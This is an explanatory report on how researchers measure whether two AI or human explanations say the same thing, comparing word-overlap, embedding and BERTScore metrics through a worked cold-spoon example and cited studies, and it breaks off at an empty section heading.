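# Measuring Whether AI Models Give the Same Explanation in Different Words

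## What it means for two explanations to say the same thing

AI language models often give reasons along with their answers. Researchers compare these reasons to see whether two models, two runs of one model, or a model and a person explain something in the same way. Reading thousands of pairs is slow, so they often use a metric, a procedure that takes two texts and returns a number. Some metrics count the words the texts share. Others turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, test whether one text follows from the other, match the texts claim by claim, or have another language model judge the pair. All of these return a number for any pair of texts, so a score means little until researchers decide what counts as the same explanation.

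This report covers free-text explanations, which give reasons for an answer in ordinary language. An explanation may be a single sentence or a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and described their common purpose as answering the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?" They distinguish free text from highlights, which are words or sentences taken from the input, and from structured explanations, whose writers must follow rules such as building a chain of facts. In one of their examples, the input is a pair of sentences, one about a white dog running on a race track and one about the dog running around its yard. The label is "contradiction", and the free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither sentence contains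 this piece of general knowledge. The freedom to go beyond the input makes free text hard to compare. Two highlights come from the same input, so one can count the words they share, but two people writing freely can make the same point with hardly a word in common.

### Agreement on the answer and agreement on the reasons

Two explanations can support the same answer for different reasons. Much of the evidence comes from people doing natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *LiTEx* (2025), a scheme for sorting such explanations by type, uses the term "within-label variation" for cases where annotators choose the same label but explain it differently.

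Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) had the same five people judge two versions of each item, one with the premise as text and one with a photograph in its place, and explain each judgement. For the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement shifted between versions, they sorted all 850 pairs of explanations by hand. The annotator kept both the label and the reason in 234 pairs, and kept the label but changed the reason in 157. So when the label stayed the same and the reason was clear enough to classify, about 40% of the reasons changed. A study that recorded only labels would have counted all 391 of those pairs as agreement. The 40% is not a general rate, because the researchers left out items with stable disagreement and the photograph gave people new evidence to cite.

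Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations in two inference datasets into eight types. Annotators who gave the same type of reason mostly chose the same label, but those who chose the same label often gave different types of reason. The types themselves account for some of this, since "absence of mention" explanations (the premise leaves the matter open) go mostly with the neutral label.

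Two explanations of the same type can also give quite different reasons. In one item, an author began with hunches about agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches were unrealistic. Two annotators chose "contradiction" and both drew on background knowledge, so they match on label and type. But one reasoned that people who plan to write about a subject usually know something about it, while the other reasoned that the author had offered evidence.

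### Four explanations of a cold spoon

Take the question of why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, and four explanations of it:

- **A:** "Metal carries heat away from the hand faster, so the skin cools more, though both spoons are at room temperature."
- **B:** "The two are equally warm. What differs is how quickly each draws warmth out of your fingers, and steel does so far more quickly."
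- **C:** "Metal carries heat away from the hand slower, so the skin cools more, though both spoons are at room temperature."
- **D:** "Metal does not hold heat, so the spoon itself is at a lower temperature."

A and B are correct. C is A with one word changed, which makes it false, because losing heat more slowly would not cool the skin more. D is an understandable mistake, but spoons that have been in the same room for a while are at the same temperature. Whether two explanations match is a separate question from whether they are true. It is also separate from their faithfulness, which is the degree to which they reflect what actually produced the model's answer.

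All four explanations support the same short answer, that the metal spoon feels colder. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a measure of answer consensus that reaches 1 when every answer is the same. These four would score 1, even though A and C contradict each other about why the spoon feels colder. If the question were instead whether the metal spoon really is at a lower temperature, A, B and C would support "no" and D would support "yes".

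People can mean at least six things when they call two explanations the same. Two explanations have the same topic if they are about the same subject, and the same answer if they support the same short reply. They share a central idea if they attribute the same effect to the same cause. They are logically equivalent if neither could be true while the other is false. They make the same set of claims if, when both are split into single statements, every statement in either has a counterpart in the other. They follow the same sequence of steps if those counterparts also appear in the same order.

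| Kind of sameness | A–B | A–C | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | yes | yes | yes |
| Same answer (the metal spoon feels colder) | yes | yes | yes |
| Same central idea | yes | no | no |
| Logical equivalence | not strictly | no | no |
| Same set of claims | in part | in part, with one reversed | no |
| Same steps in the same order | no | no, though the layout is identical | no |

A and B are not logically equivalent. Suppose both spoons have just come out of warm water and are at 30 degrees in a room at 20. The first sentence of B is then true, but the last clause of A is false. B is also about steel, while A is about metal in general. Almost anyone would still call A and B the same explanation, so logical equivalence is too strict a test here. It is too weak a test in mathematics, because true theorems hold in all circumstances, which makes any two of them logically equivalent even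 if they are unrelated.

For ordinary prose, researchers mostly use a looser relation called entailment. One text entails another if a reader who took the first as true would accept the second. A reader who accepts A will accept nearly all of B. B doesn't say that the skin cools more, but a reader who accepts B will probably accept that too.

A contains three claims: metal carries heat away faster, the skin cools more, and both spoons are at room temperature. B has counterparts for the claims about heat flow and temperature, but not for the one about the skin. C repeats the claims about the skin and temperature word for word, but reverses the one about heat flow. Counting matching claims therefore scores B and C as equally close to A, with two matches out of three. To separate them, the scoring has to treat a contradicted claim differently from a missing one, or give more weight to the claim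 the explanation depends on.

B also begins with the temperature of the spoons, while A ends with it. This difference in order hardly matters in a two-line explanation, but it can matter in a proof or a long calculation, where later steps depend on earlier ones, so it makes sense to measure content and order separately. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured both for six language models that answered the same questions in seven languages, using only pairs of reasoning traces that both reached the correct answer. Average similarity of step content ranged from 0.502 to 0.629 on a scale from 0 to 1, and average agreement in order ranged from 0.307 to 0.470 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both were well below 1 even though the final answers agreed. Because the scales differ, these figures do not show that order varies more than content.

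### Hard cases

Suppose explanation E consists of A followed by "This is also why a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one, and a tiled floor colder than a rug." E contains A. The central idea is the same, E entails A, and A does not state everything in E. How similar they are depends on the direction of the comparison. The psychologist Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated objects as sets of features and proposed, among other forms, a ratio. For objects x and y with feature sets X and Y,

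S(x, y) = f(X ∩ Y) / [f(X ∩ Y) + α f(X − Y) + β f(Y − X)],

where f measures how much a set of features matters, and α and β set the penalty for features that only x or only y has. Let the features be claims and let f simply count them. A has three claims, and E has the same three plus two more. With α = 1 and β = 0, the similarity of A to E is 3/3 = 1, while the similarity of E to A is 3/5 = 0.6. With α = β = 1 it is 0.6 both ways, and with α = β = ½ it is 0.75. All of these are defensible. A teacher who wants to know whether a student's answer includes the textbook explanation needs the one-way figure. A researcher who wants to know whether two models give the same explanation needs a symmetric one, and has to decide how much an extra remark should cost.

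Two explanations can also differ only in their level of detail. "Steel conducts heat roughly a hundred times better than wood" makes the same point as "Metal conducts heat better than wood," but more precisely. The first sentence entails the second but not the reverse, just as when one explanation adds a separate point, so an entailment test alone cannot distinguish extra precision from extra content.

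The usual scale for rating sentence similarity does have a place for this. It is used in semantic textual similarity (STS), a task in which systems try to reproduce human ratings from 0 to 5. In *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), a 4 means that only unimportant details differ, and a 3 means that important information differs or is missing. But importance depends on the reader. The factor of a hundred is a detail to someone who wonders about spoons, but essential to someone choosing a material for a pan handle. Some of the Spanish data from earlier rounds of the task used a scale that merged the two levels.

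Two explanations can also cite the same fact for opposite conclusions. One person might write that metal feels colder because it conducts heat faster, and another that it feels warmer because it conducts heat faster and so warms up in the hand. The dataset that Hong and colleagues examined contains a real example, again about the author's hunches. Two annotators pointed out that the premise doesn't address the matter. One concluded that the statement could be true or false and chose "neutral". The other wrote "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic" and chose "contradiction".

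It helps to say which part of the explanations is being compared. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) divides explanations into an action (roughly, the choice that needs explaining), a reason and, in fuller explanations, evidence. The two spoon writers agree on the evidence but disagree on the action and the reason.

### Why sameness needs a stated criterion

None of these cases has a right answer until someone states a criterion of sameness, the respect in which the two explanations must match. The STS scale has no such criterion, because it combines topic, detail and meaning in a single score. A 1 means the same topic, a 2 means some shared details, and a 5 means the same meaning. The scale's own example of a 2 is "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together." A and C, which also differ by a reversal, might well score 2 or higher. That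 score would fairly describe how much they overlap, but it wouldn't show whether they name the same cause.

Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, argue that the task may be ill-defined for this reason. They write an overall rating as a weighted sum, w₁·sim₁ + w₂·sim₂ + …, where each sim is the similarity of two sentences in one respect and the weights add up to 1. Each rater chooses the weights privately. Say that A and C match completely on the temperature of the spoons (1) and not at all on the flow of heat (0). Two raters who agree on this will still give different scores if one weights the two respects equally (0.5) and the other puts nine tenths of the weight on heat flow (0.1).

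Their remedy is to attach a condition to every pair. A sentence about a windsurfer and one about a surfer riding a wave score 5 out of 5 for "the base of the object", since both stand on a similar board, and 1 for "the way the object is propelled". This helps only to the extent that the condition is clear. Tu, Xu and colleagues re-annotated part of the dataset in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) and found discrepancies on 55% of the items, which they attributed to errors in the original labels, ill-defined conditions and an unclear task definition. Specialists can often do better with a question from their own work. In *IDEAlign* (2026), by Nam, Langlois and colleagues, teachers compared comments on student essays by looking at what change each comment recommended.

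Nelson Goodman made a philosophical version of this point earlier, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He observed that any two things share some property and no two things share all of them. If being similar means sharing any property, then everything is similar to everything else, and if it means sharing all properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties does not help, because on a strict count every pair shares equally many. Counting only the important ones does not settle the question either, because which properties are important depends on who is comparing. At an airport check-in desk, for example, a bystander may sort the bags by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Goodman also argued that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing, because we are only saying that both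 have that property.

This objection also suggests a practical way to compare explanations. One can check whether each explanation attributes the cold feeling to faster heat flow out of the hand. A and B do and C and D do not, so there is no need to score pairs.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, took the criticism seriously but argued that the process of comparing two things systematically determines the respects in which they are compared. In one experiment they cite, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the context was pets than when there was no context. They also note that people's similarity ratings agree fairly well with one another. This keeps similarity usable as a subject for psychology, but it is a little worrying for anyone who collects ratings of explanations, because raters without instructions may well agree with each other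 on a respect that nobody chose.

A criterion can also state what to leave out. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) contrasts the question "similar in what respect?" with "similar after removing what?" All four spoon explanations mention metal and heat or warmth because the question is about a metal spoon that feels cold. Such overlap comes from the question, so it isn't evidence that the explanations share an idea.

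### Equivalence and graded similarity

If a criterion gives each explanation exactly one value, such as the main cause it names, then having the same value is an equivalence relation. Every explanation matches itself (reflexivity). If A matches B, then B matches A (symmetry). If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C (transitivity). The explanations therefore fall into separate groups, which one can count. Strict logical equivalence is also an equivalence relation.

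Graded similarity need not be symmetric or transitive. It is not symmetric for A and E above, and Tversky reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Tversky's example of similarity that isn't transitive, which goes back to William James, is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia in 1977 because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

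The same thing can happen with the spoon explanations. Let F be "Metal draws heat from the hand faster, and the spoon itself is colder too." F shares one cause with A and another with D, but A and D share none. A cut-off score does not fix this. If a researcher counts any pair scoring above 0.7 as the same, and A–F and F–D both score 0.8 while A–D scores 0.4, then F counts as the same as both A and D, but A and D do not count as the same as each other. The researcher needs a further rule to form groups, and different rules will give different groups.

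Goodman gives a related example of three discs. One is half red and half blue, one is half blue and half yellow, and one is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. The same can happen with inter-model agreement, the degree to which different models' outputs for the same item match under a stated criterion. Ten models could show high agreement in every pair even if no idea appears in all ten explanations.

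Yes-or-no verdicts can also be unreliable, because everyday entailment tolerates small gaps that add up along a chain of paraphrases. Some notions of sameness may have no exact version. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation captures the idea of "the same algorithm" (following the same steps), as opposed to computing the same function (reaching the same answer). That field's texts are far more exact than English prose.

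### From a criterion to a score

Many metrics start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained encoder assigns to a text so that texts used in similar ways get similar numbers. Comparing two embeddings gives a graded similarity score. Unless the user builds in a criterion, the encoder's training determines which kinds of similarity affect that score.

How useful such a score or a human rating is depends on its reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements or different raters give the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users think it measures. A reliable score can still lack construct validity.

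*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) gives an example of each problem. A language model judged whether other models' solutions to mathematics problems had the correct answer and whether they showed a particular failure, in which a solution identifies a required part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Beesetty measured the model's agreement with native speakers using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.932 for whether the answer was correct and 0.093 for the failure. Two sets of human raters reached 0.659 with each other on the failure, so the category was usable. When the same model received the instructions that the humans had read, its agreement with the second set of raters rose from 0.147 to 0.636, which shows that the wording of the criterion had made most of the difference.

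The validity problem came from how the program counted failures. About half of the failed solutions showed signs of more than one kind of failure, and the program assigned each of these to whichever of those kinds it tested for first. Any fixed order gives the same result every time, but the share of failures in this category ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% depending on the order.

Finally, a score needs a baseline, which is the similarity one would expect between explanations that do not share the idea in question. A score of 0.80 for A–B is meaningful if A–D scores 0.30, but not if A–D scores 0.78. Sun and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the average similarity of sentences from answers to different questions. A reference point near the top of the scale is useful too. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an "excess agreement" of 0.203 between GPT-5.4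 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies. That is fairly high on this scale, since two runs of GPT-5.4 on the same prompt reached only 0.272 and two different human readers reached 0.040.

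## Overlap of words and how it misleads

The simplest way to compare two explanations is to count the words they share, called their lexical overlap. Four widely used measures of it are Jaccard overlap (from botany), BLEU (machine translation), ROUGE (summarisation) and TF-IDF cosine (document search). All four are older than large language models.

### Four ways of counting shared words

Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If X and Y are the sets of distinct words in texts x and y,

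J(x, y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

The botanist Paul Jaccard published the ratio in 1901 and used it to compare the plant species of different places. Applied to text, it is Tversky's ratio with words as the features and α = β = 1, and it ignores word order and repetition.

Researchers at IBM designed BLEU in 2002 to score a machine translation against a human one, called the reference. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and a repeated n-gram earns credit no more often than the reference contains it. Then

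BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, BP equals e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference. Without this penalty, a system could score well by translating only the easy phrases.

BLEU multiplies the four precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) illustrates this with "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today." The second sentence shares two of its four words with the first but no pair of neighbouring words, so BLEU is 0 unless the user applies smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive ones.

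Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for summaries, where the main worry is that the output leaves something out. It therefore adds recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. Most users now report the F-measure, which combines precision P and recall R:

F = 2PR / (P + R).

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. No sequence length is best for all data. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites one study in which three-word sequences matched human ratings of scientific summaries more closely, and another in which single words did best on a different kind of data.

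TF-IDF comes from document search. A word that appears in nearly every document is little help in finding the right one, so Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed giving more weight to rare words. In a collection of 200 documents, her formula gives a weight of 2 to a word found in 90 of them and a weight of 7 to a word found in three. The version most people cite today, according to Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, is log(N/nₜ), where N is the number of documents and nₜ is the number that contain the word t. Multiplying this by the number of times t occurs in text x gives the weight w(t, x). Each text becomes a list of such weights, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

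cos(x, y) = Σ w(t, x) w(t, y) / [√Σ w(t, x)² × √Σ w(t, y)²].

The result ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same words in the same proportions. Spärck Jones wrote that the weight depends on "term use rather than of term meaning". That suits a search engine, which only has to find documents about the right subject.

### Comparing two models without a reference

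BLEU treats one text as the standard and the other as an attempt to match it. When two models explain the same answer, neither explanation is the standard, but the score still depends on which one the researcher calls the reference. Explanation E from the previous section is A plus a sentence about railings and floors. A has 20 words and E has 41. With E as the reference, every n-gram in A has a match, but the brevity penalty reduces the score to 0.35. With A as the reference, there is no penalty, but about half of E's n-grams have no match, and the score is 0.47.

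The usual remedy is to average the two scores, which gives 0.41 here. With more than two texts, one can score each against all the others. *SMCLM* (2025), a paper on generating paraphrases, does this to measure how varied a set of outputs is. The ROUGE F-measure is the same in both directions, since swapping the texts only swaps precision and recall. ROUGE recall alone depends on the direction. For single words, it is 0.49 with E as the reference and 1 with A as the reference.

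### The spoon explanations scored

Of the four spoon explanations, A and B name the same cause, C is A with "faster" changed to "slower", and D names a different cause. Ignoring case, A and C each have 19 distinct words and share 18 of them. Together they use 20, so their Jaccard overlap is 18/20, or 0.90. A and B together use 38 distinct words and share four, so their overlap is 4/38, or about 0.11.

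The four words that A and B share are "the", "are", "so" and "more". The match on "so" is a coincidence, because it means "therefore" in A but is part of "does so" in B. Many researchers delete common words like these four, known as stop words, before counting, which leaves A and B with no words in common.

The other measures rank the pairs in much the same order. The figures below exclude punctuation and count "spoon" and "spoons" as different words. The TF-IDF weights are computed from explanations A to D alone.

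| Measure | A–B (same idea) | A–C (reversed) | A–D (different cause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| BLEU, n up to 4, no smoothing | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1, F-measure | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L, F-measure | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| TF-IDF cosine | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Every measure ranks the contradiction (C) far above the paraphrase (B). All except BLEU, which gives both pairs 0, also rank the mistaken explanation D above B, because D uses the words "metal", "heat" and "temperature". TF-IDF penalises C more than the other measures do, since "faster" and "slower" are rare in this small collection and so weigh heavily. But no weighting of words can give B credit for words that the two texts do not share.

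### Why reversals look alike and restatements do not

C is certainly a rigged example, but the pattern in the spoon sentences follows from how people use language. A writer can usually reverse a claim by adding or changing one word, such as "not", "slower" or "before", but has to replace most of the words to restate it in fresh ones.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured word overlap in short texts of the kind that AI agents compare automatically, such as instructions and their rewrites. Naturally worded reversals of meaning had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful full rewrites averaged about 0.06. The study used only 20 original texts, all from one project, so the exact figures may not carry over to other material.

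The problem is worse for longer explanations. If an explanation has n distinct words and someone swaps one of them for a new word, the Jaccard overlap is (n − 1)/(n + 1). That is 0.90 for A, which has 19 distinct words, and above 0.99 for a reasoning trace with 300, even if the changed word reverses the conclusion.

*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) collects reversals on a larger scale, using French sentences from two Quebec statutes. Each of its 373 edits changes who is bound by a rule, what the rule covers or how much is at stake, for instance by replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). The edited sentences have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.93 with the originals, compared with 0.09 for unrelated sentences from the same statutes. The average edit therefore lowers the overlap by only about 8% of the difference between an identical sentence and an unrelated one. Baral designed the edits to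 keep the overlap high, and relied on their meaning instead of asking lawyers to rate them. That seems safe enough for a change like "must" to "may".

Changing the word order can also reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving its vocabulary unchanged. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some of them paraphrases and some not. One of its examples pairs "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York". This pair gets a perfect score of 1 on both Jaccard and TF-IDF similarity.

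BLEU and ROUGE-L take word order into account, but they do not distinguish reordering that changes the meaning from reordering that preserves it. Compared with "flights from New York to Florida", the paraphrase "flights to Florida from New York" and the reversed route "flights from Florida to New York" both get a ROUGE-L score of 0.67. Both get 0 from BLEU without smoothing.

Restatements don't always have lower overlap than reversals, so one can't simply correct for overlap. In one of the two other sets of instructions that Frias examined, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.11 to 0.50, and in the other from 0.06 to 0.79. A rewrite at 0.79 overlaps more with its original than the typical reversal does. A correction that fits one author's way of rewriting can therefore fail on another's, and overlap alone is evidence of neither agreement nor disagreement.

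### Do models from the same developer explain alike?

In *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026), McGee, Smith and Cabrera gave 90 questions from four statistics exams to 15 models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. For every question, the researchers computed the TF-IDF cosine between the explanations from each of the 105 pairs of models, making 9,450 comparisons in total.

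Average similarity was 0.509 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.481 for pairs from different developers. The gap of 0.029 is small, but its 95% confidence interval, from 0.021 to 0.037, excludes zero. McGee and colleagues obtained the interval by resampling the questions, so the gap probably does not depend on a few unusual ones. However, other models from the same four companies might show a different gap.

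Word overlap also varied a good deal by company, which the averages don't show. Anthropic's three models were the most similar to one another (0.614), and xAI's three were the least (0.414). The xAI models shared less vocabulary with one another than with any other company's models. Google's models were more similar to Anthropic's (0.533) than to one another (0.491). On average, two OpenAI models were as similar to each other as an OpenAI model was to an Anthropic one (both 0.511).

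These figures are decent evidence that some developers' models have a recognisable vocabulary. McGee and colleagues interpret them as differences in explanatory style, and state that the measure captures word usage, not deeper equivalence of meaning. The study doesn't support reading 0.509 as the degree to which two models share their reasons.

Word overlap can mislead because both explanations in every pair answer the same question. The 15 models produced 1,350 explanations. A word from one question's scenario that appears in all 15 explanations of that question, and in no others, has a weight of log(1350/15), or about 4.5 with natural logarithms. A general statistical term that appears in half of all the explanations has a weight of about 0.7. If two explanations each use both words once, the scenario word adds about 42 times as much to the numerator of the cosine formula. The measure therefore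 gives more weight to words that the question supplied to every model. The study does not compare explanations of different questions, so it is unclear how much of the 0.48 comes from the question alone.

The measure can also score contradictory statements as identical. The researchers removed stop words, and many standard lists of stop words include "not". With such a list, "The difference is significant" and "The difference is not significant" are both reduced to "difference" and "significant", so their cosine is 1.

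Real disagreements were common. Grok 4.3 answered 78.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Gemini 2.0 answered 54.8%, so Grok was right and Gemini wrong on at least 23% of them. Yet the averages combine pairs that gave the same answer with pairs that gave different answers.

A low score also wouldn't show that two models had different reasons. A and B, for example, give the same explanation but have a TF-IDF cosine of only 0.01. The gap between 0.509 and 0.481 could come from shared reasons, or equally from a habit of restating the question or going through the answer options one by one. To decide between these possibilities, someone would have to state a criterion, such as the statistical principle each explanation relies on, and check the explanations against it.

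McGee and colleagues also make a broader claim, that the AI models share a common conceptual organisation of statistics. They fitted a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and found that all 15 AI models spread their explanations over 20 topics in much the same proportions. But a topic model also works from word counts, and the AI models all answered the same 90 questions, so one would expect similar proportions even if they reasoned quite differently about each question.

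### What lexical scores are good for

*The illusion of a perfect metric* notes that lexical scores remain popular because they are easy to implement and need little compute. They are also transparent, since anyone can list the four words behind the 0.11 for A and B and see that the score has little to do with heat. An embedding model's score can't be traced to a list of words like this, and it can change when the provider updates the model.

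Word-overlap measures are the right tool when the question is whether two texts share the same wording. *WILSON* (2026), a paper on AI-written pathology reports, points out that BLEU comes close to zero on long free text unless one text closely mirrors the other, and so measures "lexical mimicry" rather than correct diagnosis. This is a serious fault in a measure of meaning, but it is useful for finding copies, because two models that write independently will rarely produce the same long run of words. If their explanations have a high BLEU score, a researcher should look for a template, a passage both models memorised, or training data that one model generated for the other, none of which would count as the models reaching the same idea independently.

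Perhaps word overlap is most useful as a control when researchers test another metric. Baral compared several metrics with five law students' ratings of how well 297 insurance clauses kept their legal meaning after a language model simplified them. The best of the embedding and entailment metrics had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect. The difference in length between the original and simplified clauses, which includes no information about their meaning, had a correlation of 0.64. The rating scheme took off a point for each error, and the most common error was an omission, which also makes a clause shorter. Jaccard overlap reached only 0.30 on the same clauses, so it helps to check more than one such simple feature.

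A stricter control holds word overlap fixed. Frias constructed reversals and restatements with the same number of shared words, so a metric could not separate them by overlap.

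## Similarity of text embeddings

Explanations A and B of the cold spoon name the same cause but share only four common words, so counting shared words cannot match them. Embeddings can do better in principle, because an encoder gives similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways, such as "hand" and "fingers". But people also use "faster" and "slower" in similar ways, so those words get similar numbers too, which causes most of the problems described below.

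### From a text to a vector

An encoder is a neural network that converts text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A stack of layers then adjusts each token's vector according to the tokens around it, so "draws" gets a different vector in "draws warmth" than in "draws a picture". The last step, pooling, reduces these to a single vector for the whole text. Some encoders average the token vectors, and others use the vector of a special marker token placed at the start.

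The choice of pooling method can greatly change a sentence's vector. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared both pooling methods in BERT, an early language model trained to fill in hidden words, and in three related models. In two of the four models, the two vectors for the same sentence were almost at right angles, as if they came from unrelated sentences, yet both kinds of vector performed about equally well on tests of grammar and meaning. In a third model, the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction but performed very differently on the tests. The closeness of two vectors is therefore a poor guide to what information they contain. However, these models were not trained to compare sentences, so the result is weaker evidence about encoders built for that purpose.

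Such encoders start from a model like BERT and go through contrastive training, which raises the similarity between texts that belong together and lowers it between texts that do not. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) lists MiniLM, MPNet, BGE and E5 among the encoders trained this way, and BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 among the models that were not. The choice of training pairs defines what counts as similar. If few pairs contrast a sentence with one that says the opposite, the training does little to lower the similarity between such sentences.

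### Cosine similarity and its scale

The usual way to compare two embeddings is to take the cosine of the angle between them. The formula is the same as for TF-IDF vectors, but the numbers in an embedding don't stand for particular words. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of the matching numbers add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and the two lengths multiply to 5 × 5 = 25. Dividing the first result by the second gives a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling every number in one vector doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on the vectors' directions. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

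Even unrelated texts can get a high cosine similarity, because trained encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone. How high depends on the encoder. By comparison, random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, a common size, have cosines within a few hundredths of 0. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested six encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one encoder (close paraphrases) and 0.189 under another (sentences with little in common).

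The encoders mostly agreed on which pairs were more similar. Their rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.813 to 0.864. The table shows three of the six encoders, using a cut-off of 0.8 to select similar pairs. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs with cosine of 0.8 or more | Share of those that people rated 0.8 or more | The same share after calibration |
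|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

Calibration here means fitting, for each encoder, a rising curve that converts its cosines into human ratings. Tacheny tried three curves, including g(s) = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), where s is the cosine, a sets the curve's steepness and b shifts it left or right. After calibration, a cut-off of 0.8 meant nearly the same thing for every encoder.

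Calibration has two limits when comparing explanations. The new scale depends on the human ratings used to fit it, and Tacheny found that calibrated scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions. Calibrating with an increasing curve also preserves the order of the scores, so if an encoder rates A as more similar to C than to B, the calibrated scores will too.

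### BERTScore and token-by-token matching

Pooling a long text into one vector blurs its details. One alternative is to compare texts step by step, and another is to keep all the token vectors and match them individually. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, took the second route. Their metric computes the cosine between every token in one text and every token in the other. Each token then takes its highest cosine as its score, whichever partner that comes from. This is called greedy matching, and it allows several tokens to choose the same partner. For a reference x and a candidate y, with all token vectors scaled to length 1,

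R = (1/|x|) Σ over xᵢ of max over yⱼ of (xᵢ · yⱼ),

P = (1/|y|) Σ over yⱼ of max over xᵢ of (xᵢ · yⱼ),

where |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens. R is recall and P is precision. They combine into an F-measure as in ROUGE, but related words earn partial credit.

Suppose the reference is "metal cools skin" and the candidate is "steel chills fingers quickly". Using invented cosines, the best matches are metal–steel at 0.8, cools–chills at 0.9 and skin–fingers at 0.7, and the best match for "quickly" is "cools" at 0.4. Recall is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7)/3 = 0.80 and precision is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4)/4 = 0.70. F is about 0.75, while the ROUGE-1 score for this pair would be 0.

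Raw BERTScores also cluster near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a baseline b by averaging the scores of a million pairs of random sentences, and rescaled each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.94 would become 0.60. The rescaling makes scores easier to read without changing their order. A rescaled score of zero means that two texts are about as similar as random sentences, so two explanations of the same thing can score well above zero just because they share a topic.

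BERTScore is a clear improvement on counting words. For German-to-English translations, its rank correlation with human judgements of single sentences was 0.550, against 0.415 for BLEU. It also had a higher AUROC, the probability that a metric ranks a random matching pair above a random non-matching pair, where guessing scores 0.5. On the PAWS dataset, which contains sentences with swapped words, BERTScore reached 0.685 and BLEU 0.527. On ordinary pairs of questions, BERTScore reached 0.761 and BLEU 0.707.

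An AUROC of 0.685 still means that a non-paraphrase scores higher than a paraphrase about three times in ten, and single-word reversals remain difficult because of how the score is calculated. A and C have 20 words each and differ in one. Even if "slower" matched nothing in A, 19 perfect matches out of 20 would give a score of 0.95. The reversal also changes the vectors of neighbouring words a little, but "slower" and "faster" are likely to match each other fairly well. BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight, but this helps only when the word that reverses the meaning is rare.

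### Concept and nuisance in one vector

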